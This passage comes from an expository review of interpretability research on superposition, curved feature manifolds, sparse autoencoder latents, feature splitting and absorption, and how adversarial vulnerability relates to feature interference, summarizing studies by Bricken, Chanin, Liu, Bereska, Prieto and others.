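A curve has two advantages over a single direction. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require some very long vectors, while a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of similar length. The model can also rotate a curve. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes their dot product large just before the line is full. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep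 growing with no peak near the limit.

Interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the count within the subspace with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

Ten of the dictionary's about 10 million latents cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Together they rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks. The number of features could therefore be 150 (the counts), ten (the latents), six (the dimensions) or one (the quantity). Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two correct descriptions of the same representation, but say that breaking a simple object into many interacting latents imposes a "complexity tax".

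This is a stronger case for a curved feature than the weekdays, because the values along the curve occur in ordinary text and the model compares them by rotating the whole curve. The latents were still useful. The group had made little progress with probes at first because it was testing for the wrong quantities.

### One curve, many latents

An autoencoder can divide a curve among any number of latents. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle and a dictionary may use only one latent to reconstruct each point. Seven evenly spaced latents leave an average of 6.4 percent of the squared length unexplained, 14 leave 1.7 percent and 70 leave 0.07 percent. An L1 penalty also favours the extra latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders trained on such a circle slightly reduced their loss by dividing the circle among more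 latents. Larger dictionaries need not divide curves more finely in practice. Gurnee's group found that dictionaries of different sizes cut the counting curve into similar pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues examined how dictionaries represent curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activation vectors for concepts that vary gradually, such as temperatures, colours and years, and trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer: the L1 design, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 active at a time.

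In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole curve, and these latents are active together. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve and is rarely active with the others. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small set accounts for the curve. Tests on artificial data with known shapes produced all three. Capture was best when about four latents were active, and allowing more led to dilution.

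In Llama, the group added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving until the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. This dilution appeared in the average over curves and designs, although the group had kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

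Someone looking for a single feature for the year will therefore find several latents, each with a sensible but incomplete label. Increasing one of them can push the activation vector off the curve instead of along it, which may be one reason steering with single latents often works badly. Labels may also omit the shared quantity. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automatic labels often omit a latent's role in counting.

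The researcher has to find the whole group of latents, and similarity between directions does not reliably show which ones belong together. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues separated the three concepts better by looking at which latents were active together or excluded each other than by comparing directions. Applied to a full dictionary, this method also found an unlabelled curve for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But the test was small, with only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

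### Circles made of single directions

A circle in a plot can also come from features that are single directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy autoencoder of Elhage's group on real text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, so each feature was the presence or absence of one word. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order in a plot of their two main components.

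The circle reflects how often the words occur together, since January appears more often with February or December than with August. In the standard account of superposition, interference is noise that the ReLU has to remove, but here some of it helps. "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct, and a negative bias removes much of the error when it isn't. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from the word alone, but other words about the band brought the R² for "Beatles" above 0.5.

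A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. This would be impossible if their directions lay in the plane of the plot, because no linear readout can recover twelve mostly independent on-off values from two numbers. The circle is a two-dimensional projection of an arrangement in more dimensions. It also depends on the layer being narrow, since the months' directions moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared as the group widened the layer.

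Other work supports a link between such shapes and word statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word embeddings of the months form a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models' representations of celestial objects form a sphere.

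Some such shapes arise without words that occur together. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no pattern of cities that go together, but the network still arranged the cities as a map. The full network was 98 percent accurate. Accuracy was 93 percent when only the two directions for the coordinates were kept, and 22 percent when they were removed. The group calls the coordinates value-coding features, because each stores a number that the network computes with. The months in the word experiment are presence-coding features, which only record whether something is there.

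### Telling the two readings apart

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of which features occur together. If it does, the shape probably comes from compressing separate features. If the shape appears without such a pattern, the network has probably learned a quantity. This test may not distinguish the two explanations for months and weekdays. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months, the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to an underlying variable that also affects how the months occur with other words.

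A more direct test is whether ordinary inputs fill the space between the known points, and whether later layers treat a point there as an intermediate value. Both should be true of a continuous feature. Separate features should leave gaps, and moving across a gap should make the model switch from one value to the next. The weekdays fail this test in the models tried so far and the character counts largely pass it, so some features may be continuous and others separate. Another test is to widen the layer. A circle that exists only because separate features lack room should then disappear, while one that the network uses in its computation should remain. This is harder to interpret in language models, because a wider model may also store more features.

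The case for superposition requires only that many features are single directions and that all the features together need more than m dimensions. A property such as "in Arabic script" has no obvious values to arrange along a curve, and the search through GPT-2's clusters found only a few clear circles. The search did not establish whether such circles are rare or whether the method missed others.

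Nobody has measured what share of the latents in a large dictionary are pieces of curves. If all of the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet came in groups of ten, like those for the character count, there would still be about 1.2 million curved features, far more than the layer has dimensions. This estimate assumes that the latents correspond to something the model represents and that no curve takes up hundreds of latents.

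## The evidence in trained networks for more features than dimensions

Researchers know the number of features, n, in a toy model. In a trained network they know only the number of dimensions, m, and have to infer n from word senses, the latents of a dictionary, the vocabulary or a statistic of the activity. Much of the disagreement about the evidence is over whether the things they count are features.

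### Word senses and compound words

The oldest evidence comes from work on word senses by Sanjeev Arora's group. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the group proved in 2018, for a simplified model of how text arises, that a word's vector is approximately a sum of its sense vectors, each weighted by how often the word has that sense. If "bank" refers to money nine times out of ten and to a river otherwise, its vector is about 0.9 times the money vector plus 0.1 times the river vector. The group then recovered sense vectors from the embeddings by sparse coding, the classical method behind today's dictionaries.

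Nobody designed the embeddings to have this structure, so it is a real finding about learned vectors. But a word's vector could equally be a sum of two sense vectors if all the sense vectors were orthogonal. The researcher also sets the number of sense vectors in advance by choosing the dictionary size for the sparse coding. An embedding is a lookup table with one fixed vector per word, and the decomposition doesn't show that later layers recover the river sense from "bank".

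*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that sums of a few mixed neurons can detect compound words. Suppose one neuron responds to "hot dog", "high school" and "blood pressure", a second to "hot dog", "real estate" and "prime minister", and a third to "hot dog", "credit card" and "ice cream". Only "hot dog" activates all three, so a threshold on their sum detects it, although no single neuron does. A layer of 512 neurons has about 22 million different sets of three, so a code like this has room for far more compound words than neurons.

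The paper does not claim that the number of features, n, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. Showing this would require a list of more than m compound words and a check that one readout separates them all. A few well-separated compounds are equally consistent with a layer that has dimensions to spare.

### A layer of 512 neurons with 4,096 latents

The best-known count comes from Bricken and colleagues, whose dictionary has eight latents for every neuron in the layer. They rated a sample of the latents blind, and at least half scored as quite interpretable. If that sample represents the whole dictionary, at least 2,000 or so latents are interpretable, about four times the number of neurons.

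The encoder recovers all 4,096 values from the activation vector, but this is not evidence for more features than dimensions, because a latent's value is whatever the encoder computes. An encoder with random weights would recover its own latents just as well. Recovery is a test only when the value is computed independently of the encoder, as with the formula for Arabic script. The group had such formulas for four latents.

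The group also chose the ratio of eight latents per neuron. Its dictionaries for this layer ranged from one to 256 latents per neuron. Several readable latents can share one underlying property, as the latents for different parts of Arabic words do.

Latents scored far above neurons in the ratings, which shows that neurons are the wrong units for this layer. However, a rotated code with 512 orthogonal features would produce the same contrast. The variety of readable latents suggests that the code is not purely rotated, but nobody has shown that more than 512 of them are separate properties.

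### Loss that falls with width

Another approach is to look for the interference that occurs if features share dimensions. Widening the layer should reduce this interference at a predictable rate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives such a rate and compares it with the behavior of language models.

They start from the toy model of Elhage's group, but make some features more common than others, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^α. They control how many features the network stores through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With ordinary weight decay, the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the others. With negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's vector towards length one, the network stores all the features, but their vectors overlap.

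In these two regimes, the loss depends differently on the number of dimensions, m. When a network drops features, each dropped feature adds to the loss whenever it occurs, so the loss depends on how quickly frequencies fall off. For α above 1, it shrinks as m^(−(α − 1)). When a network stores every feature, the loss comes from the squared overlaps between their directions. These average about 1/m when many directions spread evenly over m dimensions, so the loss should fall as 1/m whatever the frequencies. In toy models with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. When frequencies fall off steeply, with α above about 1.5, the 1/m rule fails and the loss falls faster.

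For language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They take its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix, which has one row per token. The dot product of that row with the last activation vector is the token's score. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the activation vector has a few thousand dimensions at most. The group examined four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from around 100 million to around 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m. To the losses on four collections of text they fitted

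L = C/m^β + L₀

where C is a constant and L₀ is a part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. The exponent β came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models they infer 0.88 ± 0.06.

The measured exponent of 0.91 rules out the explanation that wider models have lower loss because they drop fewer features. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, and at α = 1 the loss from dropped features is proportional to ln(n/m). With 50,000 tokens, widening the model from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce that loss by only 18 percent. An exponent of 0.91 means a reduction of 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from interference.

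But a language model has to score every token, so a head that scores only the m most common ones is not a serious alternative. The more plausible alternative is that the rows share components. The row for "cats" might be a direction for cats plus a direction for plurals, and 50,000 rows could be combinations of m or fewer features. The overlap measurement can't exclude this, because rows that combine m orthogonal features in varied ways have squared overlaps of about 1/m on average, as random rows do. It shows only that the rows fill the available space fairly evenly.

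The exponent has other possible explanations too. Liu and colleagues cite two accounts in which loss falls as 1/m for statistical reasons, one where many parameters do the same job with independent noise and one where the model grows while the data stay fixed. They regard both as less relevant to language models, which have far more to learn than they have room for. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, so the group has to assume that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate. Their toy models needed negative weight decay to store every feature, whereas language models apparently don't. The group suggests that the cross-entropy loss may be responsible for this difference but did not study why.

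Even if the account is right, it applies only to the output. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure any intermediate layers, and the dispute about sparse autoencoders is about those layers.

In July 2026, Anthropic described a related set of directions, each linked to one token. These directions have causal effects on the model, which the geometry of the head cannot show. They outnumber the dimensions by construction, since there is one for each token. When there are more than m directions, some are combinations of others, so pushing along one of these also pushes along a mixture of others. The causal effects therefore don't show that each direction is a separate feature.

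### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure n in hidden layers directly. They train a sparse autoencoder, add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If pᵢ is the share of latent i, their count of "effective features" is

F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where H is the entropy of the shares. If D latents are equally active, F equals D. If one latent accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. The group calls a layer superposed when F is greater than m.

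They checked the measure on 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons. The count from a trained dictionary correlated at 0.94 with the same count computed from the toy model's own weights. They also tried it on small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, where features are active too often for superposition to work well. However far they compressed these networks, F did not rise above m, and performance collapsed instead. A count above m is more informative because the measure does not produce one for every compressed network.

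For Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features peaked in an early layer of neurons. A caption in the paper gives 10,000 for this layer, or 20 times the number of neurons, while the text gives 5,600, out of 21,000 latents that were active at all. Both figures are more than ten times the number of neurons.

F depends on the dictionary as much as on the network, so neither figure is an estimate of n. Suppose each latent splits into two that are never active at the same time, each with half the original activity. The entropy rises by ln 2 and F doubles, although the network has not changed. Bereska and colleagues tested for this on a small network with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off if the L1 penalty was strong enough but kept growing if it was weak. They did not run this check on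 Pythia, where the count is most interesting, because they used existing dictionaries instead of training a range of sizes.

F can also be too low. If one latent accounts for half of the activity and 1,000 others share the rest equally, F is only 63. A layer of 100 neurons with 1,001 perfectly readable features would then count as having no superposition.

The group interprets F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and appeals to Shannon's source coding theorem. But the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to transmit a message, and converting that into a number of neurons requires further assumptions. The group sensibly recommends using the counts only to compare networks measured in the same way, but determining whether n exceeds m requires an absolute count.

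### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Superposition could explain why such inputs exist. If two feature directions have a dot product of 0.04, raising one feature by 0.1 moves the other's reading by 0.004. An attacker who changes a hundred such features by 0.1 each, all with signs that push the reading the same way, can move it by 0.4. Ordinary inputs almost never contain such a combination, so training does little to make the network robust to it.

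The link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability is well established in toy models. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability more than tripled in the Elhage group's toy model as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. Models that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable. They then trained the models on attacked inputs, which made them more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models, the average interference was twice as large without this training. The arrangement of the features also mattered, because vulnerability dropped when they formed opposed pairs.

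Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a small classifier whose input contains evidence for each of n classes. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the input linearly into m dimensions, a = Ex, and then gives each class c the score w_c · a. For a change δ of limited length, the one that most raises a target class t above a source class s is proportional to

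Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. This mostly confirms that the search works, since the formula holds for any linear network, whether or not its class directions overlap.

They also found that none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes. In a related test, the share of attacked inputs that the network still classified correctly fell steeply as they added classes.

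| Width of the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Even with one class per dimension the figures fall short of 100 percent, possibly because this measure also counts ordinary mistakes.

An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct answer, which is recomputed from the altered input. This makes the disappearance of attacks less surprising, because a network that is always correct can't be successfully attacked. With one dimension per class, the network can keep all the totals separate and answer correctly, but with fewer dimensions it can't. The experiment therefore shows that compression causes errors an attacker can find, but it can't show whether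 a network trained on real data compresses its features this way.

In image classifiers, changing the size of a bottleneck altered the structure of adversarial attacks but did not eliminate them. Stevinson and colleagues inserted the bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers, using image collections with 10 to 200 classes. According to Shi and colleagues, adversarial robustness on the ten-class CIFAR-10 remained low and roughly flat as the bottleneck changed. For each attack, the group measured how far it pushed the score of every class and compared this with the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the source and target classes. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

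The number of dimensions could account for part of this trend. To a first approximation, an attack changes the score of class c by w_c · Δa, where Δa is the resulting change in the activation vector. The overlap pattern is w_c · (w_t − w_s), which uses the same class directions. A successful attack has to move the activation at least partly towards w_t − w_s. If its direction were otherwise random, the average cosine between Δa and w_t − w_s would be about 0.64 in 2 dimensions and 0.26 in 10. Some correlation would therefore appear, and would shrink as the number of dimensions grew, even if the attacker weren't specifically exploiting overlaps.

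The group also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without a bottleneck and increased the weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a layer with 384 dimensions can behave like a much narrower one. Overlap between features in such a layer would not mean that there are more features (n) than dimensions (m), because the network might have crowded its features into a small part of the layer.

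In ordinary networks, where the features are unknown, researchers have relied on indirect measures, and two of these suggest opposite conclusions. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, hardened to different degrees against attacks. At the same number of active latents, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and write that they can't think of another explanation. One possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail, which would leave simpler activations that any dictionary could reconstruct more easily. The number of dimensions, m, is also unclear in this experiment. The paper lists widths of 256 to 2,048 for the network's four stages, whereas Stevinson and colleagues give 512 dimensions for the vector ResNet-18 uses to predict classes.

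Bereska and colleagues also applied robust training to ResNet-18 networks, on a different image collection, and used entropy to count effective features. The count fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. In smaller networks, robust training increased the count by up to a factor of two when the task had two classes and cut it by up to 60 percent when the task had ten. They conclude that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't.

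Both measures depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers features, so the conflict may come from the measures rather than the networks. Either way, vulnerability is poor evidence for superposition in a particular network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and there are several competing explanations, such as reliance on patterns in the data that predict the label but are easily disturbed.

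### More neurons with the same number of weights

If neurons are mixed because there are too few of them, adding neurons should help even when the network gets no extra weights. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that comes close to testing this. In it, Kong and colleagues split each neuron into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On Boolean logic tasks, neurons became less mixed and accuracy rose, especially where neurons had been serving many features. The same change improved image classifiers, including convolutional networks.

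This result is what we would expect if there were a shortage of neurons, and it comes from an intervention rather than a comparison of existing models. But each added neuron also adds a nonlinearity, which could improve accuracy by itself. Shi and colleagues did not find a direct test of the related prediction by Elhage's group that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, need less superposition.

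### What a decisive test would need

A convincing demonstration would show that one hidden layer with m dimensions holds more than m named features, that a single specified readout recovers all of them, that they can't all be derived from a smaller set, and that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues supply part of this design. They define the packing degree as the number of features that a single readout of a specified kind recovers to a specified accuracy, divided by m, and the claim is that it exceeds 1.

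The features have to come from outside the dictionary and have labels that anyone can check. For a layer of 512 neurons, a researcher might list 2,048 properties before looking at the activations. Properties that the current token determines should not count, since even a random network has more token identities than dimensions.

The kind of readout matters because a linear one limits what the test can show. If a purely linear readout recovered 1,024 features perfectly from 512 neurons, all 1,024 values would be weighted sums of the same 512 numbers plus constants. At least 512 of the features would then follow from the others, which would disprove the claim that the network represents more independent features than it has neurons. Imperfect recovery is also limited. When features are uncorrelated, the R² values of a linear readout from m neurons add up to at most m. (Rescaled to equal variance,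 uncorrelated features behave like orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the fractions of their squared lengths that lie within an m-dimensional space add up to at most m.) With 1,024 uncorrelated features and 512 neurons, the average R² is therefore at most 0.5.

The readout needs a nonlinear step, such as a threshold after each weighted sum. This is consistent with the width bounds for linear readouts, which allow a small absolute error on every feature. An error of 0.1 is harmless if a threshold at 0.5 follows. Without the threshold, it adds 0.01 to the squared error, which is ten times the variance of a feature present in one input out of a thousand.

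Accuracy can also be misleading for rare features. If a feature is active on one input in 1,000, a readout that always marks it absent is right 99.9 percent of the time. To reach an R² of 0.9, an on-off readout can be wrong on at most about one input in 10,000, counting both misses and false alarms.

Ruling out a smaller set of features is harder. With 25 languages and 40 topics, one can name 1,000 properties of the form "in French and about dogs", but they all follow from 65. A researcher could try to compute each property from the others, using functions at least as powerful as the readout, and discard any that can be computed this way. If the days of the week lie on a circle, they would have to count as the two dimensions they occupy, not as seven features. The researcher should also fit the same readout to an untrained copy of the network, because layers with suitable random weights already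 make the AND of any two features readable. Only features that are much easier to read in the trained network would count.

To show that the network uses a feature, the researcher would change the feature's value and check for an effect that was predicted in advance and is larger than the effect of a random change of the same length. With more than m directions, moving along one inevitably shifts the raw readings of some others, so the test should require only that no other feature crosses its threshold. The researcher could test a random sample of the features. If 100 out of 200 randomly chosen candidates passed every check, the estimate for all 2,048 would be 1,024, with a 95 percent interval of about 880 to 1,170, which is well above 512.

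This test could establish the strong claim for one layer but could not refute it, because the list might leave out most of what the layer represents. Shi and colleagues also note that a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately.

The table compares the main studies against these requirements. It includes the experiment by Prieto's group in which a small autoencoder stored which of 10,000 words were present.

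| Study | Candidates | Dimensions | Checked against outside labels | Smaller set ruled out | Use by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4,096 latents | 512 | four latents | no | tested on individual latents |
| Liu and colleagues | over 50,000 tokens | a few thousand | only through the loss | no | yes, at the output |
| Bereska and colleagues | 5,600 or 10,000 effective features | about 500 | no | no | not tested |
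| Stevinson and colleagues, image classifiers | 10 to 200 classes | from a fifth of the classes to all | through accuracy | no | yes, at the output |
| Prieto and colleagues | 10,000 words | 1,000 | yes, with mixed accuracy | no | built into the task |

None of these studies meets all the requirements in a hidden layer of a language model. The word experiment comes closest to meeting the requirements for named features and a single readout, but its network's only task was to reproduce the list of words.

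Compound words might be a good place to start in a real model. There are many thousands of them, a text search can label them, and the last token alone doesn't determine whether one is present. But random layers also make combinations of two tokens readable, so it would be important to compare the results with those from the untrained network.

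## Whether different dictionaries find the same features

If the latents of a dictionary are the network's own units, a second dictionary for the same layer should also contain them, even if it is wider or starts from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be broken into smaller ones. Testing this requires compute to train more dictionaries, but no labels.

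### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their 512-neuron layer. The smallest has one base64 latent, which seems to be active on every token of base64 text. The middle dictionary has three. One responds more strongly to letters, and another is the digit latent described earlier. The third is active on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the group realized only after noticing that it responds strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. The largest dictionary has many more base64 latents.

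Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one latent into several more specific ones, does little harm, since "base64" and "digits in base64" are both correct labels. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that a dictionary of unlimited size would return. Similar features in this set have similar directions, so a small dictionary returns one latent for a whole cluster. If this is right, choosing the correct width matters less, because a narrow dictionary summarizes a wide one. But in their own comparisons, latents merge as well as split as the dictionary grows. Splitting can also continue after the dictionary has found all the real features, because extra latents still lower the training loss.

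### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

A more damaging kind of splitting occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) calculate how an L1 penalty affects such a pair.

Let g be the direction of the general feature, "starts with S", and s the direction of the specific one, "is the word short". The directions are orthogonal, and each feature has the value 1 when present. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active on "short". If a share δ of the general feature is moved into the specific latent, that latent's dictionary direction becomes s + δg, and the general latent's encoder weights become g − δs.

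| Input | General latent | Specific latent | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" (g) | 1 | 0 | g | 1 |
| "short" (g + s) | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s | 2 − δ |
| neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected penalty is

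p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which is lower by δp₁₁ than without the change. Training therefore favours δ = 1, where the general latent is silent on "short".

The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow to a length of √(1 + δ²) without increasing the penalty, which real training recipes prevent. If the penalty includes that length, the penalty for "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). As δ rises from 0 to 1, this falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, so absorption reduces the penalty by less but still reduces it at every δ above 0.

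Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and a dictionary of four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only with another (the general one), absorption appeared, even though there were enough dimensions and latents for every feature. Absorption also appeared, more weakly, when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general feature's latent then returned 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. A BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption.

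Which dictionary is correct is somewhat ambiguous. The word "short" always starts with S, so we can't tell from the activation vectors whether its own direction is s or s + g. The general latent is the misleading one, because it looks like a detector for words that start with S but has exceptions that no one would guess.

### The letter S and the word "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and used F1 to compare it with the most similar latent in each Gemma Scope dictionary. F1 is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, in the senses used for the Arabic latent. No dictionary matched the probes. The letter latents tended to be specific but miss many words in dictionaries with a low L0, and to catch more words but be less specific in those with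 a high L0.

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it was active on every such word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active there instead. Its direction has a dot product of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active as latent 6510 was on the other S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

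The group then removed latents one at a time and measured how far the score for the letter S fell relative to the other letters. On "short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they took the S component out of the latent's direction beforehand, removing the latent had little effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed S component, rather than another part of the latent, to spell the word. The Arabic latent's failure to activate on "al-" looks similar, but nobody ran this test on it.

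Absorption occurred in every dictionary the group tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The group's absorption rate probably underestimates the problem because it counts a case only if the general latents are all inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the letter to a later position.

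A feature can also split without absorption. For the letter L, one dictionary has a latent for capitals and another for lower case, and a probe that uses both does much better than a probe that uses only one.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging. If a dictionary has room for only one latent and two features often occur together, the best latent is a mixture of the two.

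The trade-off is the same as in the two-feature counterexample from *Sparse but Wrong*, except that the counterexample limits the number of active latents. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature occurs alone on 20 percent of inputs and with the specific one on 5 percent, so a single latent does best if its direction is turned about 13 degrees from the general feature towards the specific one. The latent is still active on the right inputs, but its direction is wrong, so steering with it also adds some of the specific feature. With a second latent, this mixing no longer helps, so widening the dictionary reduces hedging, but the first-letter results suggest that it increases absorption.

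*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example in which both happen to the same feature. They trained TopK dictionaries of different widths on the output of gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector, and then wrote the directions in the smaller dictionaries as sums of directions from the largest. The table follows the latent for "starts with a".

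| Latents in the dictionary | Direction of the "a" latent | Active on "ab" | Active on "ap" | Active on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a", plus a little of "as", "ab", "ap" and "ah" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a", plus 0.10 "ah" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | "a" (by construction) | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 512 latents, the general latent covers the whole "a" family, though its direction is slightly mixed. With 2,048, the dictionary has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing about 0.35 of the "a" direction, and the general latent doesn't activate on most of these cases. With 131,072, the general latent returns alongside the specific ones.

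Width may not be the main cause of this pattern. The two smaller dictionaries had 32 active latents per text, and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller ones to 128, the dip disappeared. Chanin and colleagues also found less absorption when more latents were active (higher L0), so the two groups agree that too few active latents make the problem worse. But Chanin and colleagues doubt that any choice of width and sparsity solves it, while Peng and colleagues expect general features to return in dictionaries that are large enough.

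### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, the combined dictionary now contains the same information twice.

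Testing every combination would take too long, so the group sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their similarity to those in the smaller one. A latent counted as novel if its direction had a dot product below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma) with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They added the novel latents to the smaller dictionary and used the others, in groups, to replace the similar latents there. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and each step reduced the error on average, so the small dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse.

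Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones. The group explains this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each coloured shape, so only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although there are still only six features.

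Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts they could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

The decomposition is weaker evidence than the transplants. Bricken and colleagues point out that related features should have similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. A separate Einstein feature might well have a direction close to those of "scientist" and "Germany", and the second autoencoder would still break it up. The decomposition shows that latents share components, but showing that Einstein is only the sum of its components would require testing whether the network responds differently to the whole direction than to its parts.

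### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries of the same width on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after rescaling to length one) of at least 0.7 in each case.

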